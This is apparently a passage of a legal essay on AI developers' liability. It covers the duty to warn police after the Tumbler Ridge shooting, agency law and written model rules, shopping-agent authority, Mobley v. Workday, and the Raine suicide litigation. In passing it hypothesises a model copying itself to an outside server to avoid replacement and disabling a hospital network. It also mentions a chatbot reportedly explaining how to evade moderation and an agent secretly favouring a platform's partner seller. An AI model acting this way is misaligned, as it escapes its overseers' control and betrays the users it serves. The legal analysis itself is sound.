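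Lior favors a narrow duty for AI companies, and the comparison with therapists has some merit. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and the company can read the messages, close the account and call the police. Breaching confidence also harms a developer less than a therapist, whose profession depends on confidentiality. Lior observes that weak online privacy, usually a failing of the law, makes a duty to disclose easier to justify here.

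On the other side, even therapists are poor at predicting violence, and the people who review flagged chats typically have less training, have never met the user and deal with far more people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a chatbot's 700 million weekly users are planning an attack. A classifier, a program that sorts conversations into dangerous and harmless, catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 900 plotters and about 700,000 harmless users. Human reviewers then clear 99% of the harmless users and keep every plotter, which would be an excellent result. The company still sends the police about 7,900 names, and roughly eight in nine belong to people who were joking, writing fiction or venting.

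Each of those people may get a visit from armed officers. Others who hear about these visits may stop telling the chatbot about violent thoughts, including some whom it would have persuaded to seek help. Lior also worries that a broad duty would push companies into surveillance for governments, perhaps in breach of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches.

A broad duty could also have the opposite effect, because if liability follows from knowing about a threat, a company can reduce its liability by not looking. Lior expects courts to reject such willful blindness, given how much evidence of serious harm there already is. They could draw on *Tarasoff*, which covers what a therapist should have determined. But that test relies on therapists' professional standards, and AI companies have hardly begun to develop their own.

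It may also be unclear whom the company has to protect. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighborhood, and within a day he did. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he had not indicated which child, though it suggested that a readily identifiable group of victims might be enough. Requiring an identifiable victim makes more sense for warnings to victims than for reports to the police, who can start by investigating the user. But the parents in *Thompson* also lost their claim that the county should have told the local police.

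### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to one of the lawsuits, quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the reason was "gun violence activity and planning." Employees reviewed the conversations, and OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened another account. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI says it discovered the second account only after the shooting. Altman later apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

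OpenAI has said that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral. Lior describes that threshold as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. After the first lawsuits, in April 2026, OpenAI wrote that it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat "against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Complaints filed in September 2026 add that the global affairs team, under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect the company's public image, and that Altman ratified the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any role. One complaint makes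 the allegation "on information and belief," a phrase lawyers use when they do not yet have direct proof.

If the allegation is true, it would help the plaintiffs prove carelessness and seek punitive damages, but it would not establish that OpenAI owed a duty. A company is not careless merely because it lets managers overrule investigators. A jury would view a manager who thought the threat was too vague very differently from one who feared bad publicity.

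Families of seven victims sued in April, and thirty more plaintiffs, including students and teachers, sued on September 2. British Columbia sued on September 21, alleging that OpenAI's leadership had rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* summarizes the complaint). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province and the local school board want to recover public money, including the cost of policing, health care and a replacement school, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI*, an analysis by a commentator also named Sharma (2026).

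In its claim for negligent undertaking, the province alleges that OpenAI publicly took on the task of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. *Paz* is an obstacle, because OpenAI's silence in June 2025 made nobody in Tumbler Ridge less safe than if it had never reviewed the account. The timing of OpenAI's public statements is another obstacle. It wrote that it "may refer" imminent threats to the police in August 2025, two months after it had reviewed the account, and made a firmer statement in April 2026, so nobody could have relied on either statement in June 2025. The province might find earlier statements, or argue that officials relied on the August one during the following winter.

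OpenAI first tried to move the dispute to Canada, arguing in September that British Columbia's courts and jurors were best suited to a case about local policing, mental health treatment and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could let some families recover little more than funeral costs. The choice of law also matters because *Tarasoff* binds California's courts but not Canadian ones.

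### OpenAI's answer on the duty to warn

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI and Altman asked the federal court in California to dismiss all 41 Tumbler Ridge suits. They denied having any duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had argued that *Tarasoff* should apply because ChatGPT acted much like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. The defendants answered that neither they nor ChatGPT "are 'licensed psychotherapist[s]' under California law" (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

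This is true, but it is a stronger objection to applying the statute than to applying *Tarasoff*. The statute protects licensed therapists from liability unless a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. An unlicensed company doesn't get that protection. *Tarasoff*, decided in 1976, based the duty on a relationship with a dangerous person, and a court could find such a relationship outside therapy. But if judges extended that duty to OpenAI without the statute's limits, a chatbot company could owe the public more than a psychiatrist does, which would be odd. A court that wanted to extend the duty would probably have to adopt those limits too.

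The limits could defeat the Tumbler Ridge claims. The "real people" in the alleged finding could be the pupils of one school, some smaller group, or nobody in particular. If Van Rootselaar had mentioned the school, the plaintiffs could argue that its pupils and staff were the kind of group that *Thompson* did not exclude.

Under *Tarasoff*, the duty depends on whether the danger is serious, even if the attack is not imminent, so OpenAI's threshold may be stricter than the duty would allow. The shooting came eight months after the flag, and a teenager who is planning a massacre for next winter is dangerous, though not imminently so. But the same gap makes it harder to prove that a call to the police would have saved anyone. The police would have had to do something in June that still mattered in February, and in *Tarasoff* the officers questioned Poddar and released him.

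Federal privacy law gives OpenAI a reason to set a high threshold for reporting users. The Stored Communications Act restricts what covered providers may disclose about their users' messages. It lets them tell the authorities when they believe in good faith that an emergency involving death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure. If the Act covers ChatGPT, a state-law duty to report less urgent threats could force OpenAI to violate one law or the other. OpenAI might avoid this conflict by getting users' consent in its terms of service.

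OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. This argument has little bearing on the claim that the company should have called the police, because that claim concerns a call that nobody made. It matters more to the allegation that ChatGPT helped with the attack.

That allegation may be the plaintiffs' best way around *Tarasoff*. The California Supreme Court explained in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that a defendant generally has no duty to protect someone from a danger it did not create unless it has a special relationship. If ChatGPT's answers made the attack more likely, the plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI helped create the danger and owed ordinary care whatever its relationship with the user.

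The chat logs will matter a great deal, and the two sides describe them very differently. In early December Judge Jacqueline Corley ruled that most of the logs quoted in the court papers could become public, and the court released a less redacted version of OpenAI's motion. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. *Mother Jones* magazine had reported that ChatGPT told her how to get around OpenAI's moderation and how to make a 3D-printed gun. The plaintiffs claim that an update in the fall of 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version, said she would switch to another AI tool, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less.

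Both sides can use the 1,800 refusals. They suggest that the written duty to refuse worked most of the time, which is evidence of care. But the count leaves out the requests that ChatGPT granted, and one of those may have been enough. A plaintiff could also ask how a company whose model refused the same person 1,800 times failed to notice that she was dangerous. OpenAI could answer that a refusal by software does not by itself alert any person, and that its staff did notice her first account and closed it.

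### The Florida State University motion

OpenAI took a similar position over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The important difference is that OpenAI denies knowledge in the Florida case. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, its own employees read the conversations and discussed what to do, so it cannot say that nobody looked. The Florida plaintiff may have to persuade the court that OpenAI should have looked harder. Florida is also a less promising place to bring this kind of claim. A state appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a case against a psychiatrist, although the legislature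 has since changed the rules on disclosure by therapists.

The two cases show why Lior worries about companies that stop monitoring. OpenAI faces greater legal risk in the case where its safety system found the user.

*Gavalas v. Google* may test an intermediate case. A father alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, encouraged his son Jonathan to kill himself so that Jonathan and the chatbot could be together. According to the complaint, as Lior describes it, Jonathan's account was flagged 38 times in five weeks, and Google never restricted it. If no employee read the flags, the court might have to decide whether a company knows what its software has detected. Because the victim was also the user, the father does not need to show that Google owed a duty to strangers, but it is less obvious whom Google should have called. Lior suggests that even adult users might name an emergency contact.

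### Referrals in practice

OpenAI now presents police referrals as a regular part of its work. In a post on October 30, 2026, it reported making more than 200 in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) both note that the post gives no figure for an earlier quarter. Bot Mutiny adds that the post does not say where the referrals went or what came of them. OpenAI plans to publish more data in early 2027 in its first report on community safety.

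For a service with hundreds of millions of users, 200 referrals in three months is a tiny number. The threshold for referral may be very high, or few people may tell a chatbot about a real plan. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which without knowing how many cases the reviewers rejected.

The same post describes measures that fall short of calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account for violating its rules on violence. These steps burden a harmless user much less than a police visit does. A jury in a negligence case could also expect these precautions, whatever its view of referrals to police. But OpenAI can no longer monitor a conversation once ChatGPT ends it, and a user can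 open another account, as Van Rootselaar did.

A court could treat the 200 referrals as evidence that reporting is practical. OpenAI would answer that it made them voluntarily, and that a jury shouldn't turn caution into a duty. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 might also keep the referrals out of the Tumbler Ridge trials, to the extent they reflect safety measures adopted after the shooting.

On December 3, 2026, 21 state and local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, asking them to have humans review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports their complaint that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate that they plan to harm others. The letters set no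 penalty for ignoring these requests.

Florida's attorney general wants legislation that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. As described, the legislation would punish companies for what their chatbots did but would not require them to report anyone. British Columbia's attorney general has proposed changes to Canada's Criminal Code to ensure "human accountability for AI's actions," which also isn't obviously a reporting duty. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that self-regulation was risky and that there was still no meaningful system of independent oversight.

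Lawmakers who wanted a duty to report dangerous users could model it on the federal law on child sexual abuse material. That law requires online providers to report apparent cases they know about to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The law does not require providers to search for the material, so they don't have to monitor everyone, but those that don't search will find few cases to report. Threats would also be harder to define in a statute, because an abusive image is usually illegal whatever the sender meant by it, while the sentence "I'm going to shoot up the school" may be a plan, a lyric or a joke.

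## What agency law says about instructions to an agent

If the model were a human employee of the developer, the passer-by could rely on vicarious liability, without proving that the developer was careless or that its product was defective. The developer would argue that it had forbidden the employee, in writing, to help anyone build a bomb. Employers have made this kind of argument in court since at least 1862, and it has rarely succeeded.

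### Why a program is not an agent

Agency is the legal relationship in which one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the American rules, it arises when both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Employees are agents of their employers, and lawyers are agents of their clients. An agent has the power to "affect the principal's legal relations" (*Restatement*, quoted in Desai 2026). For example, an agent can commit the principal to a contract, and the principal may have to pay for the agent's wrongs.

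Paying for someone's work, or hoping to gain from it, is not enough to make you a principal. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott describes a lawsuit over a website that published an email accusing a woman of owning looted art. A commercial sponsor had given the site's operator $8,000. The judges agreed that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's actions because it had no right to control what the operator published.

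Comment e to section 1.04 of the *Restatement* excludes computer programs from being principals or agents. DeMott, who led the drafting, explains that both must be legal persons, which programs are not. A program is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, its user is in the same legal position as the user of a broken fax machine. DeMott adds that such a malfunction is not like an employee's "frolic", a private escapade for which the employer does not have to pay.

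Because the model is not the developer's agent, the passer-by has no vicarious claim against the developer and has to argue product liability or negligence instead. But the developer also cannot present the model as a servant who disobeyed instructions.

Some writers would treat advanced programs as agents. An essay in Communications of the ACM argued that a sufficiently sophisticated program is neither a thing nor a tool, and that recognizing it as its principal's legal agent would protect both users and the people who deal with them. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, proposed an analogy with *respondeat superior*, an employer's vicarious liability. Lior expects it to give the industry a stable liability regime and accident victims a remedy. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), she listed *respondeat superior* among the traditional doctrines that AI has yet to displace.

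A court that adopted the analogy could judge the model's answer as if a human had given it, even without giving AI systems legal duties of their own. The developer's main defense would then be its written prohibition.

### Employers who had forbidden the act

In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the company gave its drivers a card saying they "must not on any account race with or obstruct another ...". One driver drove across the path of a rival company's omnibus and caused an accident. The company had to pay despite the card, because the driver was doing his job and acting for his employer's purposes. The trial judge had told the jury that the company would not be responsible if the driver had acted for a purpose of his own.

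Blackburn, one of the judges, gave the example of a footman who drives the coach because he thinks it is in his master's interest. Driving is no part of a footman's work, so the master would not be liable for the damage. Courts have since had to decide whether a prohibition limits the job itself or only how an employee may do it. In *London County Council v Cattermoles Garages Ltd* (1953), the English Court of Appeal held a garage liable for the driving of an unlicensed garage hand, even though it had forbidden him to drive. His work included moving cars about the garage, though he was supposed to push them. Twenty years later, in *Iqbal v London Transport Executive*, the employer was not liable for a conductor who drove a bus. London Transport had put up notices saying that conductors must never drive, but according to the judgment on BAILII, a free case database, it escaped liability because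 driving was not a conductor's job.

The rule against helping with bombs looks more like the omnibus card. The model's job is to answer questions, and it answered one it should have declined. The developer could reply that helping with bombs is outside the model's job, as driving was outside the conductor's. That argument is hard to sustain when the model is allowed to give the same formula to a student who hasn't announced a plan.

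American courts have reached similar results, even in criminal cases. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), hotels in Portland, Oregon, had organized an illegal boycott, agreeing to favor suppliers who contributed to a fund for attracting conventions and to buy less from those who did not. The manager of one hotel and his assistant testified that they had twice told its purchasing agent to take no part in the boycott. The agent admitted threatening a supplier anyway, out of "anger and personal pique". The court upheld the hotel company's conviction, partly because the company had issued instructions without enforcing them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks".

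The general rule in the opinion makes no exception for a company with strict enough enforcement, although that phrase might suggest one. A corporation is liable under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, for what its agents do within the scope of their employment, even if they act against express instructions. The judges relied on the purpose of that act, so the decision does not directly govern injury claims, but their reasons are still relevant to AI developers. They thought that employees under pressure to make profits would not take general instructions to obey the law very seriously, and that the company would keep the profits from any violation. A developer also has commercial reasons to make its model helpful, and these can conflict with its rules on refusal.

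The judges also expected liability to make owners supervise their staff better. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual tools of supervision (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on AI agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. Even if Kolt is right, that is a poor reason to excuse the developer from liability, because the developer can still decide whether to release a model it cannot supervise.

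### A model with ends of its own

The exception in the omnibus case survives in section 7.07 of the *Restatement*. An employee acts outside the scope of employment when the act belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A delivery driver who abandons the route to rob a bank is clearly outside the scope. The exception does not apply when the employee has a personal motive but also intends to serve the employer. The purchasing agent's anger therefore did not help the hotel, since he was still dealing with one of its suppliers.

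Most model failures would not meet this legal test. A model that answers the bomber's question is doing what the company built it to do, but for the wrong person. Even the attack by Claude Mythos 5 in the British test would resemble the omnibus driver's maneuver if the model was trying to finish its assigned task.

Suppose instead that a model working on a company's software copies itself to an outside server so that nobody can replace it, and the copy disables a hospital's network. Nobody asked for the copy, and it serves no customer. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec bars the model from adopting self-preservation as a goal, so OpenAI could argue that the model was on a frolic.

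To argue that the model was serving itself, the developer would first have to show that it had purposes of its own. Ayres and Balkin write in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, and warn that rules based on intention might let people avoid liability. Here the lack of intention would hurt the developer, because a model without intentions could not have meant to serve itself.

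The developer might prefer a looser idea of intention. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay point out that courts have always inferred intent from conduct and attributed it to corporations, which have no minds. They argue from this that autonomy should not end an inquiry into liability, but a developer could use the same point to argue that a model that copies itself and hides the copy is pursuing a goal. That goal, however, would have come from the model's training and the instructions people gave it, whereas an employee's private motives come from a life outside work. This difference seems a good reason not to extend the exception to AI at all.

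Some courts would not ask about purpose. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship turned some valves on the drydock where the ship was under repair and flooded part of the dock. He was not serving the Coast Guard, but a federal appeals court held the government liable because sailors on shore leave predictably cause some damage. Under that approach, a written rule against self-copying would be evidence that the developer foresaw the risk. In California, the argument would probably also conflict with AB 316's ban on the autonomy defense.

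### The $900 camera

In contract law, an instruction can protect the principal more, depending on who knows about it. Instructions already affected liability in Roman law, where, as Mukherjee and Chang recount, a master owed the full debt if his slave made a deal on his orders, but owed no more than the value of the fund for ordinary dealings with a fund the slave managed.

In modern agency law, an agent's actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, including implied authority to fill gaps in the instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who must send a document overnight for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. The agent may reasonably choose a $95 courier over $75 postal delivery. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may owe the principal the extra $50.

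An agent has apparent authority when the other party reasonably believes the agent is authorized and that belief traces back to something the principal did. DeMott describes one case without apparent authority and one with it. In the first, a man bought $115,757.36 worth of scrap railcars with a check that bounced, and the seller sued a company that had given him an email address. The court ruled for the company, reasoning that if an email address were enough, even a night watchman who had one could sign the company's contracts. In the second, Thomas Edison's record company had secretly told its agent to hire singers only on terms that tied their pay to ticket revenue, but the agent promised them unconditional pay. The promise bound the company because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit.

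Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without review by an individual. Under section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no human knew of the deal. The official commentary, from 1999, calls the electronic agent a tool but adds that courts might read the definition differently if AI one day enables programs to act autonomously.

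Suppose a woman gives a shopping agent her card and store login, asks it to buy a camera, and tells it not to spend more than $500. It buys one for $900.

If the seller knew nothing of the limit, she probably has to pay. A human shopper would have lacked actual authority, but would have looked authorized because she handed over her card and login. If a court treats the program as a tool, it reaches the same result by attributing the order to her. She could demand the extra $400 from a human shopper, but with software she needs a legal claim against the deployer or the developer to recover it.

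Section 10 of the Act lets individuals undo certain errors they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. It doesn't obviously cover an error by a user's own agent. Riedl and Desai expect banks to reverse many such purchases, and sellers' systems to reject orders above a customer's credit limit. Those checks would stop a wildly expensive purchase, but they would not have stopped a real shopping bot from paying $31.43 for a dozen eggs. The user also can't count on her bank to reverse the charge, because federal protection against unauthorized credit card charges does not cover a charge by someone with apparent authority, and she gave the agent her card.

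The buyer is much better off if the seller knew about her limit. If the agent mentioned the $500 limit while negotiating and the seller accepted the order anyway, the seller could not reasonably have believed that the agent had authority to spend $900. On the tool view, she could argue that the order was a mistake and that the seller knew it. She would have to return the camera, because keeping it after learning the facts would count as approving the purchase. The seller's negotiator may also be a program, in which case it's possible that no employee saw the message. The Act treats an electronic message as received even if no individual is aware of it, though receiving a message isn't quite the same as knowing what it says.

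A published specification falls somewhere between these cases. If it requires the model to respect users' spending limits, a seller who has read it still doesn't know her limit. The rule could even hurt her, because the seller can say that it trusted the agent to stay within whatever budget she had set. Publication helps her when it gives sellers something they can check. Suppose the specification requires a confirmation code from the user for any order above $500, sellers see this rule at checkout, and this seller accepted a $900 order without a code. The seller then had reason to doubt the agent's authority. If the two sides had agreed to use the codes to check for errors, section 10 might also let her cancel, provided that she had followed the agreed procedure and the check would have caught the mistake.

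### Whose instructions count

The woman is the obvious principal in the camera example, but OpenAI and the deployer also give the model instructions. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions above the deployer's and the deployer's above hers. This ranking is evidence of control, but agency also requires the model to act on someone's behalf. When it shops for a camera, it acts on behalf of the woman, who has the least authority over it.

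Courts have had to decide who is responsible when a worker takes direction from more than one business. In *Standard Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1909), the company supplied a winch and its operator to a contractor that was loading a ship. The operator, who lowered the cargo on signals from the contractor's men, made a mistake and injured a longshoreman. The U.S. Supreme Court held Standard Oil responsible because the operator was still its employee, and by following the signals he was cooperating with the contractor, not working under its control. A developer that trains a model and can withdraw it looks rather like Standard Oil, and the user looks like the contractor's men who gave the signals.

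The developer would prefer a comparison with franchising. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that Domino's was not liable for sexual harassment by a supervisor at a franchised restaurant. Domino's set detailed standards for making and delivering pizza, but the franchise owner hired and disciplined the staff. A specification could resemble those standards when it deals with tone or formatting, which deployers can change. The comparison is a bad one for the ban on helping with bombs, because the developer lets nobody override that rule. The passer-by could therefore use the ranking to show that the developer had kept control over the conduct that injured her. A contract that made the deployer responsible would not bind her, since she never signed it.

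Ranked instructions also create a problem of loyalty. A human agent must put the principal's interests first. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for under $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the platform behind it has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for and never learns she overpaid by $25. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which software does not owe.

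They trace the risk to the system prompt, where a platform can put secret instructions that outrank the user's. The February 2025 Model Spec approved of an assistant that declined to discuss a competitor's product. That is fine if everyone understands that the assistant works for the seller, but not if a shopper thinks it works for her. In their other example, which involves no secret deal, the agent passes over the cheapest phonograph because a seller with a higher price has pledged to end animal cruelty, a cause that training has taught the model to favor.

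Under agency law, a principal can consent to an agent's conflict of interest, but only after learning the facts that matter. A platform might argue that users consented because the ranking of platforms above users is public, but the shopper can't learn about the deal behind her $450 purchase from that general ranking.

If a human agent hides that he is buying for someone else, the seller can hold him personally to the contract. Riedl and Desai describe bots that book restaurant tables for resale. When nobody turns up, the restaurant has no customer to bill and may not be able to find out who built the bot. Riedl and Desai propose training models to be loyal and to disclose whom they represent, and suggest that courts might hold developers liable for leaving disclosure out.

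They also think that good practice can protect a company, and cite eBay, which defeated a suit by Tiffany over counterfeit goods. But eBay was spending almost $20 million a year on trust and safety, with 4,000 staff. Its win supports enforcing a rule, but is little evidence of the value of merely writing one.

### When the company is the agent

The most important American case so far on AI and agency rests on the theory that a company can be an agent through the program it runs, even though the program itself cannot be one. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through a hiring platform run by the software company Workday and was turned down for all of them. He says that one was for work he was already doing as a contractor, and that he applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 a.m.

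Federal laws against job discrimination define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Workday could count as an agent because its customers had allegedly handed over to it the traditional function of rejecting applicants. It made no difference that software did the rejecting, because the software allegedly took part in deciding whom to hire. A spreadsheet takes no part in that decision, so a company that sells spreadsheets would not be an agent if an employer used one to filter out people over forty.

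Lin was worried about a gap in responsibility. At the hearing she asked about a vendor that knows its tool rejects graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know. Workday's lawyer conceded that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. It appeared that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

The ruling is narrower than it may sound, because Lin was interpreting the word "agent" in particular statutes. One of her reasons for holding Workday answerable was that its customers did not seem to control it tightly. In ordinary agency law, a lack of control would count against finding an agency relationship at all. She also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims for lack of facts about intent, and at this early stage she took Mobley's other allegations as true.

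In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed on behalf of a group of applicants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On June 22, 2026, she also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on that of its customers, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). Lin disagreed, because under that law an agent is directly liable for its own part in the discrimination. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate.

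A written duty would do little to help Workday against the remaining claims. Those claims concern the tools' effect on applicants, so an instruction to ignore age would not excuse Workday if its tools still rejected older applicants at a higher rate without an adequate justification. The instruction would be more useful against a charge of intentional discrimination.

It is less clear whether Lin's reasoning applies to a developer such as OpenAI. If a vendor builds a screening tool on OpenAI's model, the employer has delegated hiring to the vendor, and OpenAI looks more like the company that sold the spreadsheet. But an employer can paste résumés into ChatGPT and ask whom to reject. OpenAI's best argument would then be that the employer asked for advice and kept the power to decide. A rule requiring the model to leave such decisions to a person would support that argument, provided the model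 followed the rule.

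## Shifting responsibility to users and deployers

A developer can also argue that the harm was the user's fault. OpenAI did so in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit. *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025) reports that the company attributed Adam's death to his misuse of ChatGPT, which it called "unauthorised" and "unforeseeable", among other things. OpenAI argued that he should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or bypassed its safeguards. In the filing, as quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI said that its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm".

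OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claim that the chatbot told Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports OpenAI's claims that Adam told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past its warnings.

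The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He told reporters that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal. He also said that OpenAI had ignored evidence that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his parents.

OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it updated *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) to say that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the coordinated California cases were still organizing in August 2026, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved their leadership team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's defenses.

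### What a hundred referrals prove

A member of OpenAI's safety team told *The New York Times* that the company had trained ChatGPT to keep talking to users who mention suicide while directing them to helplines, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. ChatGPT was therefore carrying out a written duty when it told Adam to seek help. OpenAI cites these referrals as evidence that ChatGPT did not cause his death, arguing that he got the right advice many times and did not follow it.

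California courts ask whether the defendant's wrong was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* traces the test to *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), in which a 12-year-old boy drowned on an outing with another family. The jury found that the adults were careless but that their carelessness had not caused the death. The California Supreme Court rejected the jury instruction on causation because it could have led jurors to consider only the nearest cause. Adam's own act was the nearest cause of his death, but under *Mitchell* that does not rule out an earlier cause.

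The Raines still have to show that a safer ChatGPT would have changed the outcome. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a case about a missed cancer, a California appeals court required proof that the patient would probably have survived with proper care. Under that approach, Adam's parents could recover in full if a jury thought a safer chatbot would have given him a 60% chance of living, but they would recover nothing if it put the chance at 40%.

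OpenAI's evidence of Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts bears on whether ChatGPT caused his death. If he would probably have died even without ChatGPT, the Raines have to argue that a better chatbot would have rescued him, and courts are much less willing to hold someone liable for failing to rescue a person than for making a danger worse. But the same evidence makes it easier to argue that the harm was foreseeable, because OpenAI itself says Adam told ChatGPT about this history.

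The number of referrals is weak evidence without the rest of the conversation. The original complaint alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. That is up to 13 mentions for every referral, though some mentions were presumably in the referrals themselves. Repeating a referral also has diminishing value, because by the fiftieth it should have been clear that the previous 49 had not worked.

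One answer could also outweigh many referrals. According to eWeek, Adam wrote in late March 2025 that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to. If the full transcript confirms this, ChatGPT discouraged him from getting the kind of help that its referrals recommended.

### Misuse that the developer expected

In California product cases, a defendant that blames misuse must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. Showing that the user broke a rule isn't enough. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a driver took a Mercury Cougar above 100 miles an hour on tires that were unsafe at that speed, and one of them failed. Although speeding is illegal, a federal appeals court held Ford liable for failing to warn about the tires, because Ford should have expected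 people to drive such a fast car at high speed.

By this standard, OpenAI's terms of use do little to protect it. OpenAI evidently expected some people to use its chatbot for self-harm, since it banned that use. Its rule that teenagers need a parent's consent likewise shows that it expected teenage users, including some who would not ask for consent. The Model Spec is even stronger evidence of what OpenAI foresaw, since the February 2025 edition named self-harm instructions as a harm a model could cause by obeying a user.

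Edelson's complaint that Adam used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to act is only partly fair. OpenAI's usage policy can sensibly forbid people to ask for help harming themselves while its Model Spec instructs the model to listen when they talk about self-harm. But a 16-year-old could easily miss the distinction, especially if the chatbot sometimes answered the forbidden questions too.

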